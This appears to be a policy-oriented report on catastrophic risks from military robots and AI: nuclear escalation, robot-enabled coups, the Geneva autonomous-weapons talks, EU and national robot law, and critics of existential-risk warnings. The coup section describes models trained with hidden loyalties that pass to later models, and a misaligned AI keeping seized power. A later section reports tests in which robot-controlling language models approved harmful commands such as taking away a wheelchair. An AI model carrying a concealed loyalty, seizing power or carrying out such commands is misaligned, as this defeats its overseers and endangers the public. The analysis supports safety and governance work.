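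These replies work well against the claim that autonomous weapons could cause human extinction, but less well against the claim that they could cause massacres on the scale of Hiroshima. Maas and colleagues accept that swarms could one day do this. They also say some cases need more research, such as drones that deliver other weapons of mass destruction, and a government that uses autonomous weapons for genocide against its own people.

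### How military AI could lead to nuclear war

Autonomous weapons may do more harm by starting a larger war than by killing people directly. Maas and colleagues conclude that AI in and around nuclear forces has a significantly higher potential for global catastrophe than autonomous weapons. Thousands of nuclear warheads already exist, so a nuclear catastrophe wouldn't require billions of machines. The American war plan of 1962 would have killed an estimated 285 million people in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. By one later estimate, a war with only 100 nuclear bombs could put two billion people at risk of starvation, because smoke would block sunlight and reduce harvests. Scientists still dispute models of this effect.

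Maas and colleagues describe six ways in which AI could make nuclear war more likely:

| Where AI comes in | How it could contribute |
|---|---|
| Launch decisions | AI authorizes a launch or draws up a list of targets without proper human supervision |
| Pressure on commanders | Faster fighting, or fear of an enemy's AI, leaves people less time to check a warning |
| Supporting systems | AI fails in a power grid or intelligence system that nuclear forces rely on |
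| Information | AI-made disinformation misleads leaders during a crisis |
| Cyberattacks | Attackers use AI to disrupt nuclear command, or a country mistakes another attack for an attempt to do so |
| Balance between nuclear powers | Drones track submarines that carry missiles, so a country fears losing its ability to retaliate |

They don't rank these six against one another, but they distinguish several kinds of escalation. A government might attack deliberately because AI had given it an advantage, or because it believed false information that an attack was under way. A third country might trick two others into fighting. Or people and machines might make a series of mistakes that ended in a launch without any properly informed decision.

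In the late Cold War, the Soviet Union came close to automating its nuclear launch decisions with a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". If officials switched it on during a crisis, it could launch the country's missiles almost automatically, with only a few human operators involved, after its sensors detected a nuclear attack and it lost contact with the Kremlin. Maas and colleagues say few governments now seem interested in automating nuclear command outright, and senior American defence officials have said that a person will always take part in any decision to use nuclear weapons.

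A person involved in the decision may still have too little time to think. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more missiles. An officer with two minutes and a computer that had always been right before might decide differently. Maas and colleagues call this tendency to trust machines too much "automation bias".

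Most of these dangers come from software. Robots matter mainly in the last row of the table, where autonomous vessels might follow submarines for months or wait near an enemy's nuclear forces. Even if their owner wanted only to observe, the other side might see them as preparation for a first strike. Russia has also developed Poseidon, an autonomous underwater drone that carries a nuclear weapon.

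The same concern applies to ordinary wars that become nuclear. *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons* argues that these weapons make wars more likely to start and to spread, and that the expected harm is much greater than the benefit of sending machines instead of soldiers. This seems plausible, because a government risks less public anger if its losses are machines. But nobody has measured the effect, and a country could also shoot down an unmanned drone without the incident leading to war.

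Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* rates the severity of war as high and its plausibility as moderate. It gives these ratings because there are clear ways for war to cause massive destruction, and because researchers have described in some detail how particular AI technologies might make war more likely. In its example, the United States and China compete over Taiwan and advanced AI, develop drone swarms and new biological and nuclear weapons, and end up in a catastrophic war. Unlike Maas and colleagues, it considers future AI that can invent weapons, so the two assessments cover slightly different risks.

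A nuclear war might still leave survivors. Maas and colleagues mention analyses in which humanity recovers even after a war kills more than 99.99 percent of people, and Vermeer's team at RAND found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. Others reply that survivors with few resources might gradually die out, or never rebuild. The escalation argument is therefore a stronger reason to expect a global catastrophe than to expect extinction.

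### How robot soldiers could help someone seize power

Petrov could use his own judgement, and soldiers can do the same when a leader tells them to attack their fellow citizens. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to take over the government in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within days. But human soldiers are not a reliable safeguard. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters. The government replaced him, and other soldiers carried out the massacre.

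Throughout history, people who wanted to seize power have needed many others to help them, such as soldiers to fight and officials to run the government. These helpers can refuse, report the plot or demand something in return. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove this safeguard. If AI systems and robots could do all of the helpers' work, a very small group might be able to take over a country.

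A small plot is also easier to keep secret. Suppose each person who knows about it has a 1 percent chance of reporting it. If 200 people know, the chance that nobody reports it is only about 13 percent. If five people know and machines do the rest of the work, the chance is about 95 percent.

The plotters would need control of the AI, and Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to get it. A president could openly demand that military AI obey the president personally. Someone at an AI company could train a model to have a loyalty that stayed secret until the right moment. If that model helped build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and armies might buy those models years later. A few people could also have sole access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking and designing weapons.

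The plotters could then use their control of the AI to take over the country in several ways. If the army used many robots, they could command them through a flaw in the chain of command, a hidden loyalty or a cyberattack. They wouldn't need the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with a few battalions because nobody else intervened in time. A company or government department with a large technological lead might instead build its own robots. An elected leader might take over without fighting, by using AI to spread propaganda, watch opponents and replace uncooperative officials while gradually dismantling the limits on his or her power.

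The last of these routes requires no robots at first. Robots would matter most when people resisted, because a government that can't persuade its citizens has to rely on force. Kulveit and colleagues' argument that governments treat citizens well partly because they need them applies here to physical force.

One commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that a human coup attempt of this kind could make an AI takeover more likely, because the plotters would have to trust AI to seize power for them and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI was misaligned, it could keep the power for itself.

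### Amodei's warning about drone armies

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a similar warning in his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he predicts that if progress keeps its recent pace, AI will be better than people at "essentially everything" within a few years, though he says this isn't certain. He worries that a government with such AI could command an enormous drone army, defeat other countries and suppress dissent at home.

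Amodei doesn't want democracies to give up autonomous weapons, because he thinks they may need them for defence. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he is mainly concerned that there could be too few "fingers on the button", allowing a handful of people to operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation. In March he contrasted human soldiers, who can refuse unlawful commands, with 10 million drones controlled by a single leader (Business Today's *Misused AI could let a single leader control a 10-million drone army* (2026)).

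By then Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without the company's restrictions. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon's demands* (2026) reported that Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the military had no interest in either. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei objects to autonomous weapons largely on the grounds that current AI makes too many mistakes to choose targets without human involvement.

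Better technology could make these weapons more reliable, but that would make Amodei's warning about coups more urgent. An unreliable drone army might shoot the wrong people, but it might also fail its commander during a coup, whereas a perfectly reliable one would do whatever the commander said. Amodei also has a commercial interest in the issue, since Anthropic sells AI to the American military and intelligence agencies and might gain or lose business from new limits. Still, Anthropic had little to gain commercially from refusing a demand by such an important customer.

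### How a dictatorship could be an existential catastrophe

A dictatorship could meet Bostrom's definition of an existential risk even if it killed relatively few people. It would have to last and to control the whole world, or at least enough of it to decide humanity's future. Turchin and Denkenberger exclude risks of this kind from their list of AI catastrophes.

Past dictatorships have ended in several ways. Nazi Germany lost a war to other countries, Portugal's dictatorship fell in 1974 when its own officers rebelled, and Spain became a democracy after Francisco Franco died. But robot soldiers might never rebel, a dictator who ruled the world would have no foreign enemies, and AI could continue to enforce a dead ruler's instructions. If a dictatorship could not end in any of these ways, people might never be able to recover their freedom.

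A coup in one country would meet few of these demanding conditions. Rival countries might build robot armies too. Until AI was self-sufficient, the new dictator would also depend on human workers, who would keep some ability to resist. A coup could therefore be a disaster for one country without threatening humanity's whole future. But a group that seized power in the country with the best AI might overtake its rivals, especially during an industrial explosion.

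### Whether shared command would prevent a coup

Engineers could build a robot army that acts only when several people approve an order. The United States has a similar rule for its land-based nuclear missiles, which no officer can launch alone, but the rule doesn't restrain the president, who can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. To prevent a coup by the country's leader, the people who approve the use of robots inside the country would have to include some whom the leader couldn't dismiss, such as judges or legislators.

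Davidson and colleagues favour rules that make AI systems refuse to help with coups, independent checks for hidden loyalties, and wider access to the most powerful AI, so that no small group has exclusive use of it. In principle, robot soldiers could be better than people at refusing illegal orders, because a government can't frighten or bribe them. However, in Sun and colleagues' tests, leading models' refusals transferred badly from text to robots. A coup might also begin with a legal dispute, such as a contested election, in which the robots would have to work out whose orders were lawful.

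Shared command also slows decisions, and a commander who expects a drone attack within seconds can't wait for a judge's approval. One answer is to let robots defend themselves against other machines automatically, but require many people to approve any attack on a person or any domestic operation. Governments might accept such limits more readily if their rivals did the same, but they would struggle to verify this, because a software update could change who commands the drones after inspectors have counted them and left.

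## How governments and international bodies have treated robots and AI

Governments mostly deal with robots and AI separately. Diplomats discuss armed robots in Geneva, AI regulators concentrate on large models in data centres, and product-safety officials write rules for robots in factories and homes. But in 2016 and 2017, two parliaments studied robots and AI together, and one considered mentioning the survival of humanity in a resolution on robots.

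### The British inquiry of 2016

The UK House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began an inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence*, came out that October. The MPs recognized that robotics and AI were different subjects, since most robots worked without any AI, but studied them together because they expected robots to become the hardware that learning software would use for physical work.

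The MPs quoted a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "potentially our worst mistake ever". But they spent most of the report on jobs, skills, bias, privacy, legal responsibility and research funding. Tania Mathias, the committee's acting chair, said it was "too soon" for rules covering the whole sector, according to Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn*.

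Specialists in existential risk had a chance to influence the inquiry. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) lists a joint submission from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and two similar organizations. The four organizations proposed a commission like the one Mary Warnock led on the ethics of IVF in the 1980s. The MPs later recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

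The institutes may have helped persuade the MPs that Britain needed a commission, but the innovation foundation Nesta had proposed something similar. The MPs also gave more ordinary reasons for a commission. In their summary, they wrote about biased software, unexplained decisions and unpredictable behaviour, and did not mention extinction.

### How the European Parliament removed "the survival of the species"

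The European Parliament began with stronger language. Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on robots for its Legal Affairs Committee. Her draft, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016), mostly concerns who should pay when a robot causes harm. But one of its recitals, the introductory clauses that give the reasons for a resolution, warns that AI could surpass human intellectual capacity within a few decades. It adds that if people did not prepare, they might lose control of their own creation and perhaps the ability "to ensure the survival of the species".

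The committee adopted its own version in January 2017, the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The full Parliament passed the final resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), on 16 February. The three texts differ in these ways:

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Committee report, January 2017 | Final resolution, February 2017 |
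|---|---|---|---|
| When AI might surpass human intellect | Within a few decades | In the long term | In the long term |
| What could follow | Loss of control, and perhaps a threat to the species | Nothing stated | Nothing stated |
| Human control | Something that humanity might lose | Humans should control intelligent machines "at all times" | Same as the committee report |
| Research on risks | Short-term checks to understand "real risks and opportunities" | Research on possible long-term risks | Same as the committee report |
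| Recital on taxing robots' work | None | Suggests examining such a tax | None |

The survival clause therefore disappeared in committee, before the full Parliament voted. It is not clear who removed it or why. Parltrack's *Activities of Angel DZHAMBAZKI related to 2015/2103(INL)* records an attempt by one member, Dzhambazki, to soften the recital in October 2016. He proposed saying that AI could threaten humanity "at some future point" if people did not monitor it closely, but kept the reference to the survival of the species. In the same set of amendments, he tried to delete Delvaux's proposals for a European robotics agency and for considering a basic income.

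The committee had also commissioned a study from the legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), she warned that Western fear of robots, which she traced to stories such as the Golem, could hold back the industry. She opposed the term "smart robot" partly because it might encourage fantasies about conscious machines. Despite these concerns, the study doesn't explain why the clause was deleted, because Nevejans thought its point about human control was worth repeating. In some respects she went further than Delvaux, and wanted strict outside control of research on self-replicating robots and of any attempt to make robots conscious. She thought a conscious robot might outcompete humanity through natural selection.

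The final resolution is less dramatic than the draft, but some of its requests are more cautious. In the new paragraph on research, members ask the European Commission to study long-term risks and to apply the precautionary principle when robots move from the laboratory to the market. Members may have wanted to avoid alarming language without rejecting the concern behind it. They may also have been thinking of long-term risks such as unemployment.

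In January 2017, Future Timeline (2017) was still quoting the survival clause as the committee's view, although the text had already changed. It also quoted Delvaux as saying "We are not talking about weapons", so Parliament was treating robots and AI together but leaving armed robots to others.

### The weapons talks before November 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as booby traps and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

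Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons hold a Review Conference about every five years. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the 2021 conference failed to agree on limits for autonomous weapons because Russia, the United States and others resisted. The members sent the subject back to a group of experts and reaffirmed principles from 2019, including that humans must remain responsible for the use of these weapons at all times. The American delegation said it preferred a non-binding text that would clarify what international law already requires. Stern attributed Russia's position to its traditional reluctance to commit itself in advance.

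In 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set 2026 as the target for a treaty, but news reports differ about what he wanted done by then. According to A News, he wanted countries to conclude a legally binding treaty by the end of 2026. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* describes 2026 as his deadline for starting negotiations. His 2023 policy brief, *A New Agenda for Peace*, supports A News's version, because it called on countries to conclude the treaty by 2026.

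Support for negotiations was broad by then. In autumn 2026, the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for an instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that 163 of the UN's 193 members had backed this call. But a General Assembly resolution can't force a country to negotiate, and a majority there can't override a veto in a forum where every country has one.

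The experts had also finished a report setting out "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026), with Amnesty International and the coalition Stop Killer Robots, wanted the Review Conference to use this report as the basis for a protocol, which adds to the convention and binds the countries that join it. They asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate the protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

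### What the Review Conference agreed

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November. According to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years*, around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Some formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, and diplomats spent hours of the last night on a few words.

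The member states agreed that a group of government experts would spend two years "elaborating" an instrument and recommend its legal status. The experts could propose a binding protocol or something weaker, such as a political declaration. The member states would have to adopt a protocol by consensus, so the countries that resisted in 2026 could block it in 2028.

One of the disputed words in the mandate was "negotiate". Yeni Şafak, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reported that some delegations refused to accept it, so the conference settled on "develop". CNA and A News give the agreed word as "elaborate", and the difference may come from translating a French report. The choice mattered to the countries that objected because agreeing to negotiate would have suggested that they accepted the goal of a treaty.

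People who took part in the talks or followed them closely described the result very differently:

| Person or organization | Description of the result |
|---|---|
| Julien Thöni, the Swiss president of the conference | A "significant achievement" that showed diplomacy could still work in a divided world |
| Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief | Also a "significant achievement", but a "glass half full or half empty" |
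| A diplomat from a country that wanted new laws | "disappointing but could have been much worse" |
| ICRC | A missed opportunity |
| Stop Killer Robots | A "watered-down mandate" |
| Beatrice Fihn, of the advocacy group Lex International | "pushing the can down the road for two more years" |
| Max Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute | Agreement just to talk, "for the 14th year" |

Nakamitsu stressed that a binding treaty was still possible. Her optimism is reasonable compared with 2021, because the experts now have to produce an instrument by a deadline instead of just continuing their discussions. But the opponents of a treaty gave up little by agreeing to more talks, since they can still reject whatever the experts write.

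Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty elsewhere, without the countries that object. Some observers and former military officials told reporters that states should be ready to consider this. Campaigners suggested the same in 2021, citing the ban on anti-personnel landmines, which willing countries agreed outside the convention in 1997. That ban put pressure on some countries that never joined, but in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it because they feared Russia, which had never accepted the ban. An autonomous weapons treaty without the United States, Russia and Israel would leave out some of the countries most likely to build these weapons, and its members might also doubt it during a war.

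### Humanitarian law and existential danger

Most of the official argument concerns international humanitarian law, the rules that govern conduct in war. Soldiers must distinguish fighters from civilians, for example, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. A weapon that picks its own targets may be unable to make these judgements, and it may be hard to hold anyone accountable when it gets them wrong. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. Even one drone that kills one farmer by mistake may raise these problems, so the argument doesn't depend on huge numbers of weapons or on very advanced AI.

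The British government told a meeting of the convention in November 2015 that it saw little value in new rules, because existing humanitarian law already applied to every weapon. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a group that campaigns against harmful weapons, told the Commons committee that a human should specify each target. He added that soldiers may not want to answer for a system whose behaviour they can't fully predict. Both sides accepted that humanitarian law applied but disagreed about whether it was clear enough without a treaty.

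Campaigners also use existential language. Before the conference, Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch spoke of the "existential dangers posed by autonomous weapons systems", and Carolyn Horn of Amnesty International warned of "devastating consequences for humanity". CNA reports that Pope Leo XIV and many advocacy groups have framed the issue as an "existential debate", though the phrase is the reporter's summary.

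None of these people was clearly using "existential" as Bostrom does. The three campaign groups' joint statement warned of unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks, biased algorithms and lost accountability, but did not describe any route to extinction or permanent dictatorship. CNA attributes the Pope's urgency to the fear that AI weapons will become too common to regulate. That is a good reason to act quickly, but it would apply equally to weapons that could not threaten human survival.

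A treaty based on humanitarian law could still reduce some of the catastrophic risks from autonomous weapons. If a human had to approve every target, an attacker who wanted to kill a million people would need many operators, or a few with a lot of time. The treaty would have to define approval carefully, because an operator who accepted a thousand suggestions with one click would provide little protection.

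The same treaty would do less to prevent military coups. A leader seizing power could comply with a rule requiring human control by putting loyal officers in charge of the robots. Humanitarian law also applies mainly in armed conflict, and a leader might use robots to disperse protesters or arrest legislators before one began. Someone who mainly feared coups would want rules about who commands robots at home, which the Geneva talks weren't designed to produce.

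Little evidence suggests that existential language changed the outcome in Geneva. The main opponents kept their positions, and Thöni described the coming work in terms of which weapons humanitarian law could prohibit and which ones countries could regulate. The language may have drawn attention to the talks or encouraged some of the states that supported a treaty, but those states already had humanitarian reasons for wanting one.

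### Rules for advanced AI

Warnings about catastrophe have been more prominent in policy on advanced AI, which rarely mentions robots. At the first international AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments including the United States and China signed a declaration about "frontier" models, meaning the most capable general-purpose ones. In the declaration, which does not mention robots, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation.

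The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers robots and advanced models in separate passages. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which roughly means that their abilities could cause serious harm across society. The Act's examples of such risks include help with making chemical or biological weapons, models that copy themselves, problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent", and a model's capacity to control physical systems. Physical systems would include robots, though this passage does not name them. The Act does name robots in its explanation of high-risk products, which states that increasingly autonomous robots must be able to work safely in complex environments.

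A robot foundation model might fall between these two sets of rules. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Epoch AI estimates that large robot models typically use about 1 percent as much computation as the largest AI models. If the largest models used 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> calculations, a typical large robot model would use 5 × 10<sup>24</sup>, half the threshold. But the Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and a leading general model used to control robots would already exceed the threshold. The Act does not cover military systems.

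A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to plan for catastrophic risks from their models. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, including cases in which a model evades its developer's control, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder if a person did it. The law doesn't mention robots, although a robot would be an obvious means of doing this.

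These texts contain ideas that people concerned about AI takeover had promoted for years, such as loss of control and misalignment. Their arguments therefore reached lawmakers, but it is harder to tell how much influence they had. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no rules on systemic risk. Legislators added them after ChatGPT made general-purpose models famous. Public warnings about extinction became more common at about the same time, so lawmakers may have been responding to the warnings, the new products or both.

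In 2017 the European Parliament removed a warning about the loss of human control from a resolution on robots. It later helped pass a law that treats loss of control as a possible risk from large AI models. The removed warning was also about AI, so the change doesn't show that lawmakers had come to see robots as more dangerous.

### Civilian robots in American, European and British law

Perlo and colleagues examined how American, European and British policies apply to embodied AI. They conclude that existing rules for industrial robots and self-driving cars are a good start but leave serious gaps. They see an "alarming policy vacuum" on the safety of embodied AI, both nationally and internationally, apart from a UN resolution that started discussions on autonomous weapons. They focus on civilian uses and leave China for later research.

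One gap is in safety testing. Regulators traditionally examine a machine before it goes on sale and assume that it will behave in roughly the same way afterwards. This works for a welding arm that repeats one path. But a household robot may receive new software and keep learning in its owner's kitchen after it passes its tests. Within months it may be doing things that no inspector saw. Perlo and colleagues say that high levels of autonomy and continuous learning make current rules for robots unsuitable.

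American workplace regulators have no standard specifically for robots and rely on general rules about machinery and hazards. Britain passed a law in 2024 that makes a company responsible for how an authorized self-driving vehicle drives, but it has no equivalent law for humanoids. The European Union relies mainly on product law. The Parliament Magazine's *civil law rules on robotics* reports that one speaker responded to the 2017 resolution by saying that EU legislation on machinery, product safety and aviation already applied to robots.

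South Korea took another approach and by 2016 had a law specifically on "intelligent robots", which it defined as mechanical devices that perceive their surroundings, assess the situation and move by themselves. Nevejans says fear of robots is largely absent in the Far East and thinks this helps explain why South Korea started early. Her explanation is very broad, and the law's title suggests a simpler one, that South Korea wanted to promote the development and distribution of robots.

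Responsibility for accidents is another problem. Under a 1985 European directive, the victim had to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Delvaux pointed out in her draft that this could be difficult if a robot had learned the harmful behaviour after leaving the factory. She suggested that the longer someone had trained the robot, the larger their share of the responsibility should be. Nevejans thought judges with little knowledge of the technology might struggle to apply such a rule.

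Delvaux also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", which could owe compensation themselves. Nevejans thought this idea was unhelpful and inspired by science fiction. A robot has no money, so a victim would still depend on an insurer or a human owner. The European Union never created this status. In 2024 it replaced the 1985 directive with one that treats software as a product and makes it easier to prove a defect in some complicated cases. In 2025 the Commission dropped its plan for a separate AI liability law.

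Perlo and colleagues recommend mandatory testing and certification, clearer liability, and more safety research. They also recommend industry-led standards, which could provide guidance while legislators work on slower measures, and want governments to plan for large economic and social effects. These proposals would help with injuries and some hijacking, but would do less about an AI takeover or an economy that no longer needs people.

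American discussion of robots often starts with jobs. In *Are Robots the New Chatbots?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2025) urges politicians to look for ways robots and people could work together to relieve shortages in housing, health care and manufacturing. Sexton argues that an unexpected situation is less dangerous with a slow, light humanoid than with a car, "assuming the robot is not misaligned". This assumption excludes misalignment, the possibility that most worries people who study AI takeover.

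### Restrictions on Chinese suppliers

Some American restrictions on robots depend on where the machines come from. A law passed in December 2023 bars federal agencies from buying drones from Chinese manufacturers, with some exceptions. A rule issued in January 2025 will exclude certain Chinese and Russian technology from cars that connect to outside networks, starting with software in model year 2027. Officials cited the risks of spying and sabotage for the car rule, including the possibility that a foreign government could take control of cars remotely.

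This is close to the mass hijacking that Vermeer and colleagues at RAND warn about. The car rule is therefore one of the few measures that address a way civilian robots could cause very large-scale harm. But people didn't need to believe in existential risk to support it, because a hostile government able to disable thousands of cars would be a serious security problem anyway.

Choosing suppliers by nationality also addresses only part of the danger. It makes it harder for China to hide functions in American machines, but a robot from a trusted domestic company can still have a security flaw that an attacker in any country could use.

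## How critics, the press and the public have responded

Most government rules for civilian robots deal with injuries, spying and sabotage, and many critics of existential-risk warnings think attention belongs on those problems. Newspapers have often illustrated these warnings with killer robots, and surveys suggest that many people think of robots when they hear about AI.

### The critics' case

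In June 2023, a month after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later, the *Washington Post* quoted critics who thought such claims "sound closer to a religion than research". The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, quotes both articles in *Big bang, low bar*, his reply to the critics.

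Critics mainly complain that news coverage and parliamentary time are limited, so focusing on AI takeover leaves less of both for harms such as biased hiring software and fake pornography made from real people's photographs. The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender made this case in *Scientific American* in 2023, under the headline "AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who think influential policy agendas can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms to society and the environment.

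Some people who take existential risk seriously share part of this worry. One academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books by Bostrom and Max Tegmark, but added that a danger that is easy to talk about isn't necessarily the greatest one.

Critics also think the warnings benefit the companies that build AI. They argue that a chief executive who says a product might end humanity is also telling investors how powerful it is, and that a warning about the distant future burdens companies less than a rule about software already on sale. Company heads signed the 2023 statement, but so did many academics with nothing to sell, and legislators can respond to warnings with rules that companies dislike. A company's motive is a good reason to check its claims, but it doesn't make them false.

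Other critics say the fear rests on speculation or fiction. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) re-examines Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He says both depend on the same chain of events, in which an intelligence explosion produces superintelligence, which turns out to be misaligned and lethal. If each of the three links had a 50 percent chance of holding if the previous one held, the whole chain would have only a 12.5 percent chance.

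Several of the dangers in earlier sections don't depend on every step of the argument, though examining it step by step is fair. Karnofsky's AIs are only about as capable as skilled humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities, and in a coup by a robot army, the AI would be obeying orders.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts people's statements about AI risk into chains of reasoning. Two speakers argued that culture and fiction had conditioned the public to fear AI, and one argued that talk of a superintelligent uprising obscures present harms. Another attributed the whole discussion to men's anxiety about losing status to smarter machines. Six speakers complained instead that complacency and denial were delaying work on safety. Explanations of why people fear AI can be correct even if the danger is real, so they are weaker objections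 than El Louadi's, which concerns the danger itself.

### Robots that discriminate and accept harmful orders

Robots provide some of the critics' best examples of present dangers. In *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions* (2024; journal version 2025), Azeem, Hundt and colleagues tested language models on decisions a robot might have to make, such as how close to stand to someone, what facial expression to show and whom to rescue.

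A language model's prejudices can directly affect how a robot moves. In one common method, engineers give the robot a list of actions, such as "find an apple" and "go to the table", and the robot chooses among them using the language model's estimates of how likely each is to advance the task. If the model associates a group of people with danger, the robot may avoid them or leave them until last. The models that Azeem and colleagues tested labelled "gypsy" and "mute" people untrustworthy, but not "european" or "able-bodied" people. One model proposed that a robot show disgust towards people identified as Christian, Muslim or Jewish, according to King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* (2025).

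The researchers also asked the models about harmful tasks, based partly on FBI reports of stalking and other abuse with electronic devices. The models overwhelmingly approved a command to take away a user's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Several rated it acceptable or feasible for a robot to frighten office workers with a kitchen knife, photograph someone in the shower without consent or steal credit card details. Every model failed the tests, and Hundt concludes that robots can't yet reliably refuse harmful commands. The team wants independent safety certification like that in aviation or medicine.

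These were controlled tests, so they don't show how often robots harm people in practice. The models also date from 2024 or earlier. But in the tests by Sun and colleagues described earlier, leading 2026 models still accepted most hazardous requests when controlling a robot.

The results support the critics' claim that some harms are near-term and fairly easy to study. They fit less well with the idea that work on present dangers competes with work on future ones. A robot that reliably refused to threaten an office worker would also be less useful to someone who had hijacked a million such robots. But the two kinds of work overlap only partly, and research on AI takeover won't help a wheelchair user next year.

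### A test of the distraction claim

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about catastrophe make people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. The first, in February, had 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

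Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

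The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines, in points on the rating scale. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of them were true, we would expect about three to pass the usual 5 percent threshold.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
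|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
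| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen, but most rose slightly or hardly changed. The exception was a drop of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the 5 percent level. This drop is the paper's best evidence for distraction, but it didn't recur in the larger Study 3. Participants in Study 3 also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, though they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

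This is good evidence against a simple version of the distraction claim, in which reading one frightening article makes a person stop worrying about something else, but weaker evidence about the effect of months of news coverage. The survey also named the immediate harms and asked people to rate them, which may have reminded them of problems they would otherwise have forgotten. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claims only that discussion of long-term risks does "not automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

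### Budgets and laws

A survey experiment can't show what happens to budgets or laws. If a research agency moved $2 million from studies of biased hiring software to studies of AI takeover, the first subject would lose money even if voters cared about it as much as before. To detect such shifts, researchers would have to follow grants, bills and officials' time over several years, and estimate what would have happened without the warnings about existential risk.

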